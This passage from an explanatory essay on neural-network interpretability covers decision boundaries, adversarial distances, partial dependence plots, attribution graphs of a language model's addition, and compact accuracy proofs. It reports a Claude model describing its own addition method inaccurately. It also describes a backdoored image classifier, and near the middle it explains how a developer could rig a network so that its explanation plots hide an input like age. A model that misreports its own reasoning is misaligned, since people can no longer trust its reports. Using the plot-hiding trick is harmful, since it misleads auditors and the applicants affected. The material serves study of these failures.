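Such maps can still be useful. Schulz and colleagues trained a network on clothing images, some of which had an added small pattern and a false label. The network was 90% accurate on ordinary test images, so the problem could not be seen from its accuracy. A map of 600 images showed a group of bags next to the trousers, and the images constructed for that area contained the pattern. But the researchers had included 20 images with the pattern among the 600. Without them, the sheet would probably not have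 passed through any image with the pattern.

### How close the boundary is

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured distances in the full space of images rather than in a projection. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that all their networks had classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer, then the smallest one perpendicular to the first, then the smallest perpendicular to both, and so on for 50 directions. Researchers call an image with such a change an adversarial example. Paiton and colleagues compared an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with another that had also been trained on adversarial examples, a procedure called adversarial training.

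The table converts their accuracy figures into the number of images, out of 100, that lie within a given distance of the boundary. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | 5th | 10th | Adversarial training, 1st direction | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 17 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 92 | 89 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 | 4 |
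| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 28 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 85 | 81 |

A distance of 0.25, spread evenly over 3,072 values, changes each by about 0.0045, or slightly more than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The changes stayed too small to notice even in the 50th direction for the ordinary network, but became visible at about the 20th for the adversarially trained one.

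The boundary is also close in directions between these. Paiton and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of the directions for each image and found that the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they included more directions. In a check on one image, the average distance over random combinations of all 50 directions was only about 0.09. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions rather than being isolated points. However, they counted a combination only if it reached the boundary before any pixel left the range from 0 to 1, which excluded up to 60% of the combinations for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the other.

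The number of directions also suggests that the boundaries bend. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so any direction perpendicular to that path runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. With ten classes, if each of the nine wrong answers had a flat boundary, an exact search could find at most nine directions, but the program found 50 for every image.

Paiton and colleagues measured the bending directly. On the boundary between two classes, the difference F between their scores is zero. Along a direction u within the boundary, the size of the curvature is

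|uᵀHu| / |g|

where g is the gradient of F and H is its table of second derivatives. To avoid the creases of ReLU networks, the researchers used networks with smooth units. They measured curvature for 50 images, using the first ten directions for each. At every boundary point, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. The curvature was much stronger in the subspaces of close directions than in random subspaces. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, but this difference was less pronounced in the random subspaces.

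A random slice would not have shown most of this. Slopes are much gentler along random directions than along the gradient, so a flat boundary 0.25 away would typically be about 14 away along a random direction, if that direction led towards it at all. A random slice extending one unit each way would usually show a single colour for both networks. A reader couldn't tell from it that one network had a boundary within 0.25 of almost every image, or that adversarial training had moved the boundary away.

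These distances don't hold for every data set. For an ordinary network trained on the MNIST digits, the first direction changed the answer for 98% of the images only at a distance of about 2. The search also found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of those images.

### Slices through three photographs

A slice can also pass through chosen images instead of following random directions. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) plotted classifiers' outputs on the plane through three CIFAR-10 photographs. Points inside the triangle formed by the photographs are blends of the three, and the plot extends slightly beyond it. When they used three images of random pixels instead, the plots were almost featureless. The DenseNet classifier, for example, labeled every point "bird".

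They offer a theorem to explain this. Suppose an output always lies between 0 and 1, and its slope never exceeds K. For an image of random pixels, the output is within t of its median value with probability at least

1 − K e^(−2πt²/K²) / (πt)

If K is 0.1, more than 99.9% of random images have outputs within 0.1 of the median. But the distances that Paiton and colleagues measured imply much steeper slopes. If a network is nearly certain of its answer and the boundary is 0.25 away, the probability of that answer must fall from about 1 to at most one half over that distance, an average slope of about 2. With K = 2 and t = 0.1, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Random planes may well be featureless for such a network, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

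The planes through photographs had far more structure, and Somepalli and colleagues used them to compare training runs that started from different random weights. Their reproducibility score is the share of positions where two networks predict the same class, averaged over 500 planes with 2,500 positions each. The table shows results for networks trained by ordinary gradient descent.

| Architecture | Accuracy on test images | Agreement between runs |
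|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| VGG | 93.1% | 80.9% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.0% | 66.5% |
| ViT | 75.5% | 75.1% |

Two ResNet-18 networks that are each wrong on 4.7% of the test images can disagree on at most 9.4% of them. In the plotted planes, they disagreed at about 16% of the positions. The planes therefore showed a higher rate of disagreement between runs than the test images could. More accurate networks aren't always more reproducible. MLP-Mixer was more accurate than ViT, but its runs agreed less with each other.

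Differences between architectures were also consistent. The plots of ResNet-18, VGG and DenseNet looked much alike. All three are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. The plots of ViT (a transformer for images), MLP-Mixer and a plain fully connected network differed from those of the convolutional networks and from one another. In one plane through images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, ViT and MLP-Mixer repeatedly had a region labelled "automobile" that the convolutional networks lacked. Wider convolutional networks tended to agree more between runs.

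Slices also helped to explain why test error can peak at a certain network width. When 20% of the training labels are wrong, the test error of a ResNet-18 is highest when the network is just wide enough to fit most of the training data, and falls again as the network gets wider. Somepalli and colleagues found that at this peak the planes broke up into many small regions, which changed from one run to the next. This suggests that unstable boundaries cause most of the extra errors. The regions of wrong answers around mislabelled photographs could also catch nearby test images, but they don't seem to explain the peak, because they grew as the networks got wider, even while the test error fell.

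These planes are much less suitable for finding the nearest boundary. If two photographs typically differ by 0.2 at each pixel value, they are about 11 apart, so a boundary 0.25 from one of them is only about 2% as far away as the other photograph. The direction towards that boundary also usually lies outside the plane. Blends between photographs are unrealistic too, so agreement on them may matter little for ordinary use.

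The later measurements by Paiton and colleagues fit the finding that convolutional networks resemble one another. Distances and curvatures were similar between the ResNet-50 and a larger convolutional network, and across MNIST networks from five training runs. Adversarial training changed them much more than architecture did. But two networks can have boundaries at similar distances in different places, so similar averages don't show that the networks classify inputs the same way.

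### Plots for tables of data

Many networks work with tables of data, such as loan applications. These have far fewer inputs than photographs, and analysts often plot the effect of one input at a time. Suppose a network f scores applicants on last year's income, x₁, and this year's, x₂. An individual conditional expectation curve fixes x₂ at the value for one applicant, i, and varies x₁:

ICEᵢ(x₁) = f(x₁, x₂⁽ⁱ⁾)

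This is a slice with one such curve for each applicant. A partial dependence plot is the average of the curves for all n applicants:

PD(x₁) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(x₁, x₂⁽ⁱ⁾)

The average includes combinations of incomes that no applicant has. To see the effect, suppose that both incomes run from 0 to 10, in tens of thousands of dollars, with the values of x₂ spread evenly. No applicant's two incomes differ by more than 1. The network computes

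f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 2 × max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1)

For every real applicant, the second term is zero and the score is simply x₁. But the partial dependence plot at x₁ = 9 also averages in people whose income this year is 2 or 3. For x₁ of at least 1, the result is

PD(x₁) = x₁ − (x₁ − 1)²/10

| Last year's income, x₁ | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of real applicants | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
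| Partial dependence | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

A reader would conclude that earning more than 60,000 dollars lowers the score, which isn't true of any applicant in the table. The individual curves contain the same unrealistic stretches. The curve for an applicant with x₂ = 5 rises until x₁ = 6 and then falls, but only the part between 4 and 6, where it rises steadily, is realistic.

Accumulated local effects plots avoid most of these combinations. The analyst divides the range of x₁ into narrow intervals and, for each interval, uses only the applicants whose x₁ lies inside it. If interval k runs from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ and contains nₖ applicants, the effect of crossing it is

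Δₖ = (1/nₖ) × Σ [f(zₖ, x₂⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(zₖ₋₁, x₂⁽ⁱ⁾)]

where the sum covers those applicants. The plot adds up these effects from left to right, usually with a constant shift so that its average is zero. In the example, it is practically a straight line with a slope of 1, which matches the real applicants.

Which plot is better depends on who will apply. The fall in the partial dependence plot reflects something the network does. If an applicant's income dropped from 9 to 2, the score would be −3, which the accumulated local effects plot does not show. The accumulated local effects plot can also hide interactions, because it averages within each interval. For the counting network from the first section, it is flat if all four input pairs are equally common, while the two individual curves show the opposite effects of x₁.

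The unrealistic combinations also make it possible to produce a partial dependence plot that looks benign on purpose. In the example, for any x₁ between 1 and 9, only about 20% of the values of x₂ are within 1 of it. The other 80% of the average comes from applicants who don't exist. A developer could make the network return x₁ for realistic combinations and

(5 − 0.2x₁) / 0.8

for all the others. The average would then be 5 at every income between 1 and 9, so the plot would be flat there while every real applicant's score still rose with income. The same trick could hide the influence of an input such as age, without changing a single real decision. An accumulated local effects plot is harder to fool in this way because it stays close to real applicants, although it can still hide effects that cancel.

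### Networks with nearly the same accuracy

A single score such as accuracy leaves out even more of a network's behaviour than a plot does. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained the language model BERT 100 times to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

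On 9,815 test examples of the same kind as the training data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples on average, and all 100 runs were right on 6,526 examples and wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test of syntax. Many of its examples target the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on the shortcut will answer that it does. On examples with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would have scored 50%. When the first sentence contained a phrase such as "behind the manager", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

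The runs gave fairly consistent results in five of the six main categories of HANS. For instance, nearly all of them did well where the shortcut gives the right answer. The large differences appeared mainly where the conclusion reuses the premise's words in a different order but does not follow from it. The ordinary test examples included too few such cases to reveal these differences.

This is a failure of coverage, since the networks gave different outputs once someone tested them on the right sentences. Someone had to suspect the shortcut and write sentences that would expose it, but they didn't need to look inside the networks.

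The figures come from BERT, a model released in 2018, and don't show how much current language models vary. Newer models learn from far more text before any further training, which could make their runs more alike. But McCoy and colleagues suspected that their runs would have differed even more if each had also repeated BERT's original training.

More detailed summaries can reveal some differences that accuracy does not. Duch trained small networks to identify the origin of wines from 13 chemical measurements. Two of the networks each made one error on the training data, but when he added 2% noise to the measurements and plotted the outputs, they tended to confuse different pairs of classes. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Sarwate (2023) proposes comparing the distribution of logit gaps across training runs, using the gap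 as a measure of each answer's confidence. If the distributions differ, the networks compute different functions, even if their accuracy is the same. The functions could also differ when the distributions match, because one network could be confident about the examples on which the other is unsure.

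## What reading the internals adds

In the last examples, better-chosen inputs were enough to tell networks apart. Sometimes, though, no choice of inputs is enough, or there are too many inputs to check. Researchers have worked out an example of each in detail: how language models add two numbers, and how to guarantee a network's accuracy without running it on every input.

### Addition from the outside

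Suppose we ask a language model to add two whole numbers, each from 0 to 99. There are only 10,000 such problems, so a single plot can show every answer. If the model is always right, the plot is a sloping plane that rises from 0 in one corner to 198 in the opposite one. The plane would be the same whether the model adds column by column, has memorised all 10,000 answers, or adds by rotating points around circles.

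Wrong answers are slightly more informative about how a model adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave all 10,000 addition problems to three models. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0%. All three made more errors on larger numbers, but many methods of adding would produce the same pattern.

### Tracing 36 + 59

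Researchers at Anthropic have traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to addition and many other tasks.

A language model alternates attention with layers of ordinary hidden units. Many of those units respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers study a substitute for them:

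1. They train a set of 30 million new units, called features, to reproduce the output of the hidden layers. A penalty keeps most features inactive, so only about 235 are active on a typical token, and people can often describe what a feature responds to.
2. They run the model on one prompt, hold its attention fixed, and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original output.
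3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, a feature's total input is a plain sum of contributions, each equal to an earlier activation multiplied by a weight.
4. They discard the weak contributions and group features with similar roles by hand.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram whose arrows show the contributions. It describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original.

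The graph for 36 + 59 has several parallel paths. On one path, features for the approximate size of each number feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92". On another, features for the last digits feed one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which feeds "the sum ends in 5". A third path estimates the size of the sum more precisely. The paths then combine to favour 95. The size estimate can be fairly rough because only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5.

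### Plotting features instead of answers

To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers followed earlier work on individual units and plotted the feature's activation at the equals sign for all 10,000 pairs of a and b. Unlike the plane of answers, these plots differ greatly from one another. With a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical, we can read them as follows.

| Pattern in the plot | When the feature is active | Example |
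|---|---|---|
| One horizontal band | b is in some range | b is near 57 |
| Evenly spaced horizontal lines | b has a certain last digit | b ends in 9 |
| One patch | both numbers are in some range | a is near 36 and b is near 60 |
| A regular grid of dots | both numbers have certain last digits | a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 |
| One diagonal band | the sum is in some range | the sum is near 92 |
| Evenly spaced diagonal lines | the sum has a certain last digit | the sum ends in 5 |

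The patches and grids come from an intermediate step, which Ameisen and colleagues call a lookup table because it works like a memorised addition table. They also explain why the model needs such a step. Suppose a feature receives separate information about a and b. Its activation is then

max(0, u(a) + v(b) + c)

where u and v can be any functions and c is a constant. Let f(a, b) be the sum inside the brackets. For any choice of u, v and c,

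f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same terms. A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. No single feature can therefore detect a sum directly from the two numbers.

But a single feature can detect one particular pair of last digits. If u(a) is 1 when a ends in 6 and 0 otherwise, v(b) is 1 when b ends in 9 and 0 otherwise, and c is −1, the feature is active only when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9. Ten such features, one for each pair of last digits that gives a 5, can then feed a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

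### Testing the account

The researchers tested the graph in the original model by reversing the sign of the activations in a group of features. Reversing the features for a last digit of 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for approximate size weakened the size path and left the last digit unchanged.

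The predictions were not always exact. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for a last digit of 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the particular numbers. The stronger evidence is that each intervention mainly affected the path predicted from the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. But when the researchers traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features for rough sizes and last digits as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Someone who saw only the model's outputs would have the right answer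 and a plausible but wrong account of how the model reached it.

### Why these plots work better

A plot of a feature over a and b has only two axes, like the plots that failed in earlier sections, but it is more informative for two reasons. First, it shows an intermediate quantity, and different methods of adding have different intermediate quantities even when their answers agree. Second, its axes come from a hypothesis about what the feature depends on. The prompts differ only in a and b, so the two axes cover all the variation among them.

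The plot over a and b still doesn't show what the feature does in other prompts. The feature for last digits of 6 and 9 is also active in many texts that contain no written sum. In one, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two last digits of 9, the prediction changed to 1998. In another text, the feature was active where an astronomical measurement had started at minute 6 and was likely to last about 39 minutes. The researchers found these uses by searching ordinary text for places where the feature was active.

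### Many rules or one spiral

Two other groups looked inside models that anyone can download and described addition in quite different terms.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules. They found the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic by replacing activations with those from a different problem. In Llama 3-8B, about 200 hidden units (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough for the model to answer correctly. They then plotted each unit's activation against the two numbers in the problem, a technique that Ameisen and colleagues later adopted. One unit was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded to conditions such as the first number being even.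 An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important units to at least one rule.

Switching off all the units for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to by 29% on average, from an initial 95%. The effect was only partial because several rules support each answer. Switching off units from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of units from rules that didn't apply.

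They also tested their suspicion that the model makes mistakes because too few rules apply. Slightly more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to the ones it got right, but on the problems it got wrong, the units involved added somewhat less in total to the correct answer's logit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the way models represent a single number. They found that nine quantities capture most of what addition needs to know about a number a:

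a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, at a position that repeats every *T* steps. When *T* = 10, for instance, the position depends only on the last digit. Adding the linear term *a* stretches the circles into a spiral, which the researchers call a helix.

To test this, they gave GPT-J a problem with a different first number, inserted their nine-quantity approximation of the original number's activations, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. It rose by 7.21 in the best layer, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the actual activations, which have 4,096 values. An approximation using the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and one using nine powers of the original number raised it by only 3.09.

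They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the spirals for a and b to the last token. Hidden units in layers 14 to 18 produce a spiral for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. They identify this process as the Clock algorithm, which adds angles on a circle.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, since both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Much of it comes from describing different things. Nikankin and colleagues described when individual units are active, and Kantamneni and Tegmark described the information that those units receive. Both descriptions can be true of the same unit. For example, consider a unit that receives the sum s = a + b as a spiral and computes

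max(0, cos(2π(s − 162)/100) + s/100 − 2.22)

Among sums from 0 to 198, the unit is active only for those from 150 to 180. A researcher could describe it as either a rule for a range of answers or a wave of period 100 plus a straight line, cut off at a threshold. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted formulas of this general kind to 4,587 real units in GPT-J. When they replaced the units' real values with the fitted ones, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

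The accounts disagree about whether the units together carry out a single algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues hold that they don't, and that waves are only part of a more complicated mechanism. To show that the models use the Clock, Kantamneni and Tegmark would need to find the step that multiplies the cosines and sines of a by those of b, which they acknowledge they couldn't isolate. They showed that certain layers turn the spirals for a and b into one for a + b, but not how they do it.

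Hidden units that seem to follow many separate rules may together carry out a single computation. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues found in 2024 that the hidden units in small networks that use the Pizza algorithm double an angle by numerical integration, much as many narrow strips together approximate an area. Someone describing these units one at a time might list dozens of rules without noticing that together they approximate an integral.

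The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit parts of both accounts. Ameisen and colleagues found rules like those of Nikankin and colleagues, and note that the rough and precise paths in Haiku resemble slow and fast waves. But some important features, such as one for sums that begin with 9, can't be described by the few waves in the spiral. Haiku is also a different model, so its lookup table doesn't show how GPT-J combines its two spirals. The evidence that the spiral represents numbers is therefore stronger than the evidence for either account of how the models combine them.

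### Proving accuracy without trying every input

The second problem is to guarantee how often a network is right over all its inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. There are 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible lists, so a computer can try them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of them.

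Trying every list soon becomes impossible as the lists get longer. There are about 10^18 possible lists of ten numbers. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for shorter proofs. Each proof combines a program that calculates a number from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that the network's accuracy is at least that number. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A program that always returned zero would give a valid and very short proof, but a useless one.

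To find better programs, the researchers first worked out how the networks find the largest number. Each network has one attention head and no layers of ordinary hidden units. It gives every number in the list a weight, averages the numbers' effects on the logits using those weights, and adds a small direct effect from the last number. Two tables describe most of this, and each has only 64 × 64 entries, so it fits in one plot:

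- The first table gives the score that determines each number's weight, for every possible last number in the list. It hardly varies with the last number and rises steadily with the number being weighted. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4.
- The second table gives the effect of each number on each logit. Apart from the smallest few numbers, each number raises its own logit more than any other.

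The network therefore gives most of the weight to the largest number and copies that number to the output. For example, in the list 30, 30, 31, 30, the 31 gets 3.4 times the weight of each 30, or about 53% of the total. The three 30s share the other 47%, so 31 narrowly wins if the network copies 30 and 31 equally strongly.

### How knowledge of the mechanism shortens the proof

The first short proof uses only the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Consider the list 10, 25, 40, 7, and compare the logit of the correct answer, 40, with that of some wrong answer. If we multiply the difference by the total weight, it becomes a sum of four terms, one for each number in the list. Now consider two simpler lists:

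10, 10, 40, 7
25, 25, 40, 7

If we ignore the small effects of position, the sum for the original list is halfway between the sums for these two, so if both are positive, its sum is too. The program therefore has to check only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It allows for position by assuming the worst order.

This takes about 34 million operations instead of 140 trillion, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.31%. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible values, but only with the square of the length of the list. A list of ten numbers instead of four would need about six times as many operations.

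The next proofs use more of the mechanism to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Much smaller numbers get very little weight, so the program can treat all numbers far enough below the largest as one group and assume the worst of them is present. If the network might fail in that case, the program counts every list the case covers as wrong. This is safe, but it often counts lists as wrong that the network gets right.

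The program also loses accuracy when it finds the worst case of two quantities separately. Suppose y is either 0 or 1, z is between −1 and 1, and we need the lowest possible value of

10y + (10 − 10y + z)

The true minimum is 9, because the two terms in y cancel. Minimising the two parts separately gives 0 + (−1) = −1, because the first is lowest at y = 0 and the second at y = 1. We can recover the 9 by moving the average of the second part over z, which is 10 − 10y, into the first part. The first part is then always 10 and the second is at least −1, so the total is at least 9. In the networks, this adjustment raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

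The table lists the main strategies, with operation counts rounded to a power of two. The guaranteed accuracies are averages over the 151 networks.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Group the small numbers, without the adjustment | 2 million | 34.9% |
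| Group the small numbers, with the adjustment | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the table of attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Simplify the last number's direct effect instead | 2 million | 63.3% |
| Simplify both | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Use a cheaper bound for the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |
| Use a cheaper bound for both | 2 million | 28.3% |

The first step saves the most work, reducing it by a factor of about four million while losing only four or five percentage points. Later steps lose far more percentage points for a much smaller reduction in work. The last five strategies save no work overall at this size. They simplify some parts of the calculation, but the researchers found no short way to check the copying table, so they still had to calculate it in full.

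Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, and shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. The trade-off also depended on how accurate the explanation was. Some proofs replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the number being weighted. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for networks where that pattern described the table more accurately. A proof can therefore measure the quality of an explanation as well as the accuracy of a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to judge explanations, because explanations that are both accurate and simple do better by this measure.

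### Why leftover errors block larger proofs

An explanation usually leaves out small effects that look like noise. A test on examples can ignore them if they make little difference to the answers, but a proof has to allow for the worst they could do. Suppose a calculation leaves 100 errors, each of size 1 and with a random sign. Their sum is typically about 10 in size, but a proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for 100. Adding up the errors would give the actual total, but the proof was meant to avoid that calculation.

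Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer network. The table of attention scores is the product of four smaller tables. The strongest pattern in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so that pattern alone approximates the product with only a small error. They also tried simplifying each of the four smaller tables before multiplying them, which would have taken less computation. But they then had to assume in the proof that the four leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

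More layers make this worse. Suppose an explanation adds an error of at most 0.01 in each layer, and each layer can at most double the errors it receives. After ten layers, the proof has to allow for an error of 0.01 × (2^10 − 1), or about 10. In a real network the errors may largely cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they do. They suggest that researchers might have to settle for estimates of what typically happens instead of guarantees.

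### Attempts to extend the proofs

Later work confirmed the main idea on other small problems. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues studied networks trained on group operations in 2025, a family of tasks that includes addition on a circle. They showed that a more detailed explanation of these networks gives a better guarantee for a proof of the same length.

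In all of this work, people had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes automating this with a crosscoder, which describes the activations of many layers at once with one shared list of features. At each layer, the proof multiplies the error so far by the most that the layer can stretch it, then adds the new error from assuming that features act separately. Since several features often affect the same hidden unit, the method keeps only the strongest at each unit and counts the rest as error.

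The researchers tested this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect at a typical unit. Adding a penalty during training raised this share to 60% with almost no increase in the crosscoder's error in reproducing the activations, and to 80% with a 20% increase in error. This made it possible to ignore more of the weaker features. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit in one layer preserved 63% of the performance achieved with all features, compared with 10% without the penalty.

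Even so, the method gave useful limits only within single layers of hidden units. For the whole model, the errors were too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, had the more limited goal of checking whether a substitute like the one behind attribution graphs stays close to the original model. They considered every version of a given sentence that can be made by replacing words with synonyms. Trying every combination would take too long, so they enclosed the corresponding activations in a continuous region and used a verification program to calculate an upper limit on how far apart the substitute and the original could be anywhere in it. Unlike the proofs of Gross and colleagues, each result covers only one sentence and its variants.

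For GPT-2, a typical error in layer 1 provably stays below 1 for every activation. That is not especially small, because replacing a word with a synonym can change the model's own activations by about as much. The proven limits were larger in later layers. A direct search for bad cases also found larger errors there, so the increase was not just due to a weakness of the verification program.

Training the substitute with verification in mind reduced the proven limit for one layer by about 90%. But the researchers could prove that only two or three of the 20 features most active on the original sentence would stay among the top 20 for every version of it. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases when they replaced one word with a synonym.

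Their verification program also can't yet follow a region of inputs through the whole model. Instead, they built a separate region for each layer from activations they observed there, so a guarantee for one layer doesn't carry over to the next.

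## How far explanations from the internals can be trusted

Researchers have proved explanations correct for very few networks, so they usually test an explanation in weaker ways. They check whether part of the network can do the task without the rest, or whether changing an activation has the effect the explanation predicts. These tests have the same two weaknesses as plots of outputs. Several incompatible explanations may pass, and an explanation that passes on the tested inputs may fail on others.

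### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations pass the usual tests in networks small enough to try almost every possibility. The first example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes the exclusive or of two inputs.

Researchers first tested circuits, which here means any selection of units and connections that links the inputs to the output. They removed everything outside each circuit and ran what was left. Eighty-five circuits still gave the right answer every time.

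They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. This means choosing which activations count as 0 and which count as 1. A variant of the counting network from the first section shows how that choice can leave two explanations standing:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − ½)
output = 3h₁ − 4h₂

| Inputs that are on | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
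| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

h₁ is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on". The same is true of h₂. The network could therefore compute "OR but not AND" with h₁ as the OR gate and h₂ as the AND gate, or the other way round. Both explanations fit every activation and every output in the table. In the trained network, the 85 circuits had an average of about 536 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

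An intervention can sometimes decide between two explanations. Suppose one input is on, and we replace h₁ = 1 with 0, the value it has when both inputs are off. The output becomes −2, which we can read as 0. If h₁ is the OR gate, the swap turned it off, so we would expect an output of 0. If h₁ is the AND gate, it was already off, and the output should have stayed at 1. This rules out the AND explanation, while the OR explanation is consistent with every swap of this kind.

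Méloux and colleagues tested whether such swaps would single out one explanation of their trained network. They took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. A match passed only if every swap changed the output as the algorithm predicted. In total, 159 matches passed, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

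These counts don't show how different the explanations are. Two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two, so 85 circuits may not be 85 different ways of computing the exclusive or. But the two algorithms that passed the tests are different formulas, and the results gave no reason to prefer either. Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments this didn't narrow the choice to one. They also doubted that one extra unit was enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

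### Maps that can match any algorithm

Researchers can test whether a network implements a particular algorithm by swapping an intermediate value between two inputs and checking whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction. Because a network may spread that value over many units, they often apply a reversible map to a layer's activations, swap one of the resulting values, convert back to ordinary activations, and run the rest of the network. A training procedure adjusts the map so that as many swaps as possible give the predicted output. If nearly all of them do, the researchers conclude that the network implements the algorithm. The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction.

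The maps are usually rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, provided that:

- it is possible to list all the inputs, as it is for finite texts;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
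- in every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps.

The second and third conditions give the map its power. Each input produces its own pattern of activations, so the map can treat every pattern as a special case, much as Block's conversation machine stores a reply for every conversation. The map can also turn each swap into a pattern that produces the required answer, because some pattern leads to each output. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only converts the resulting pattern into an output.

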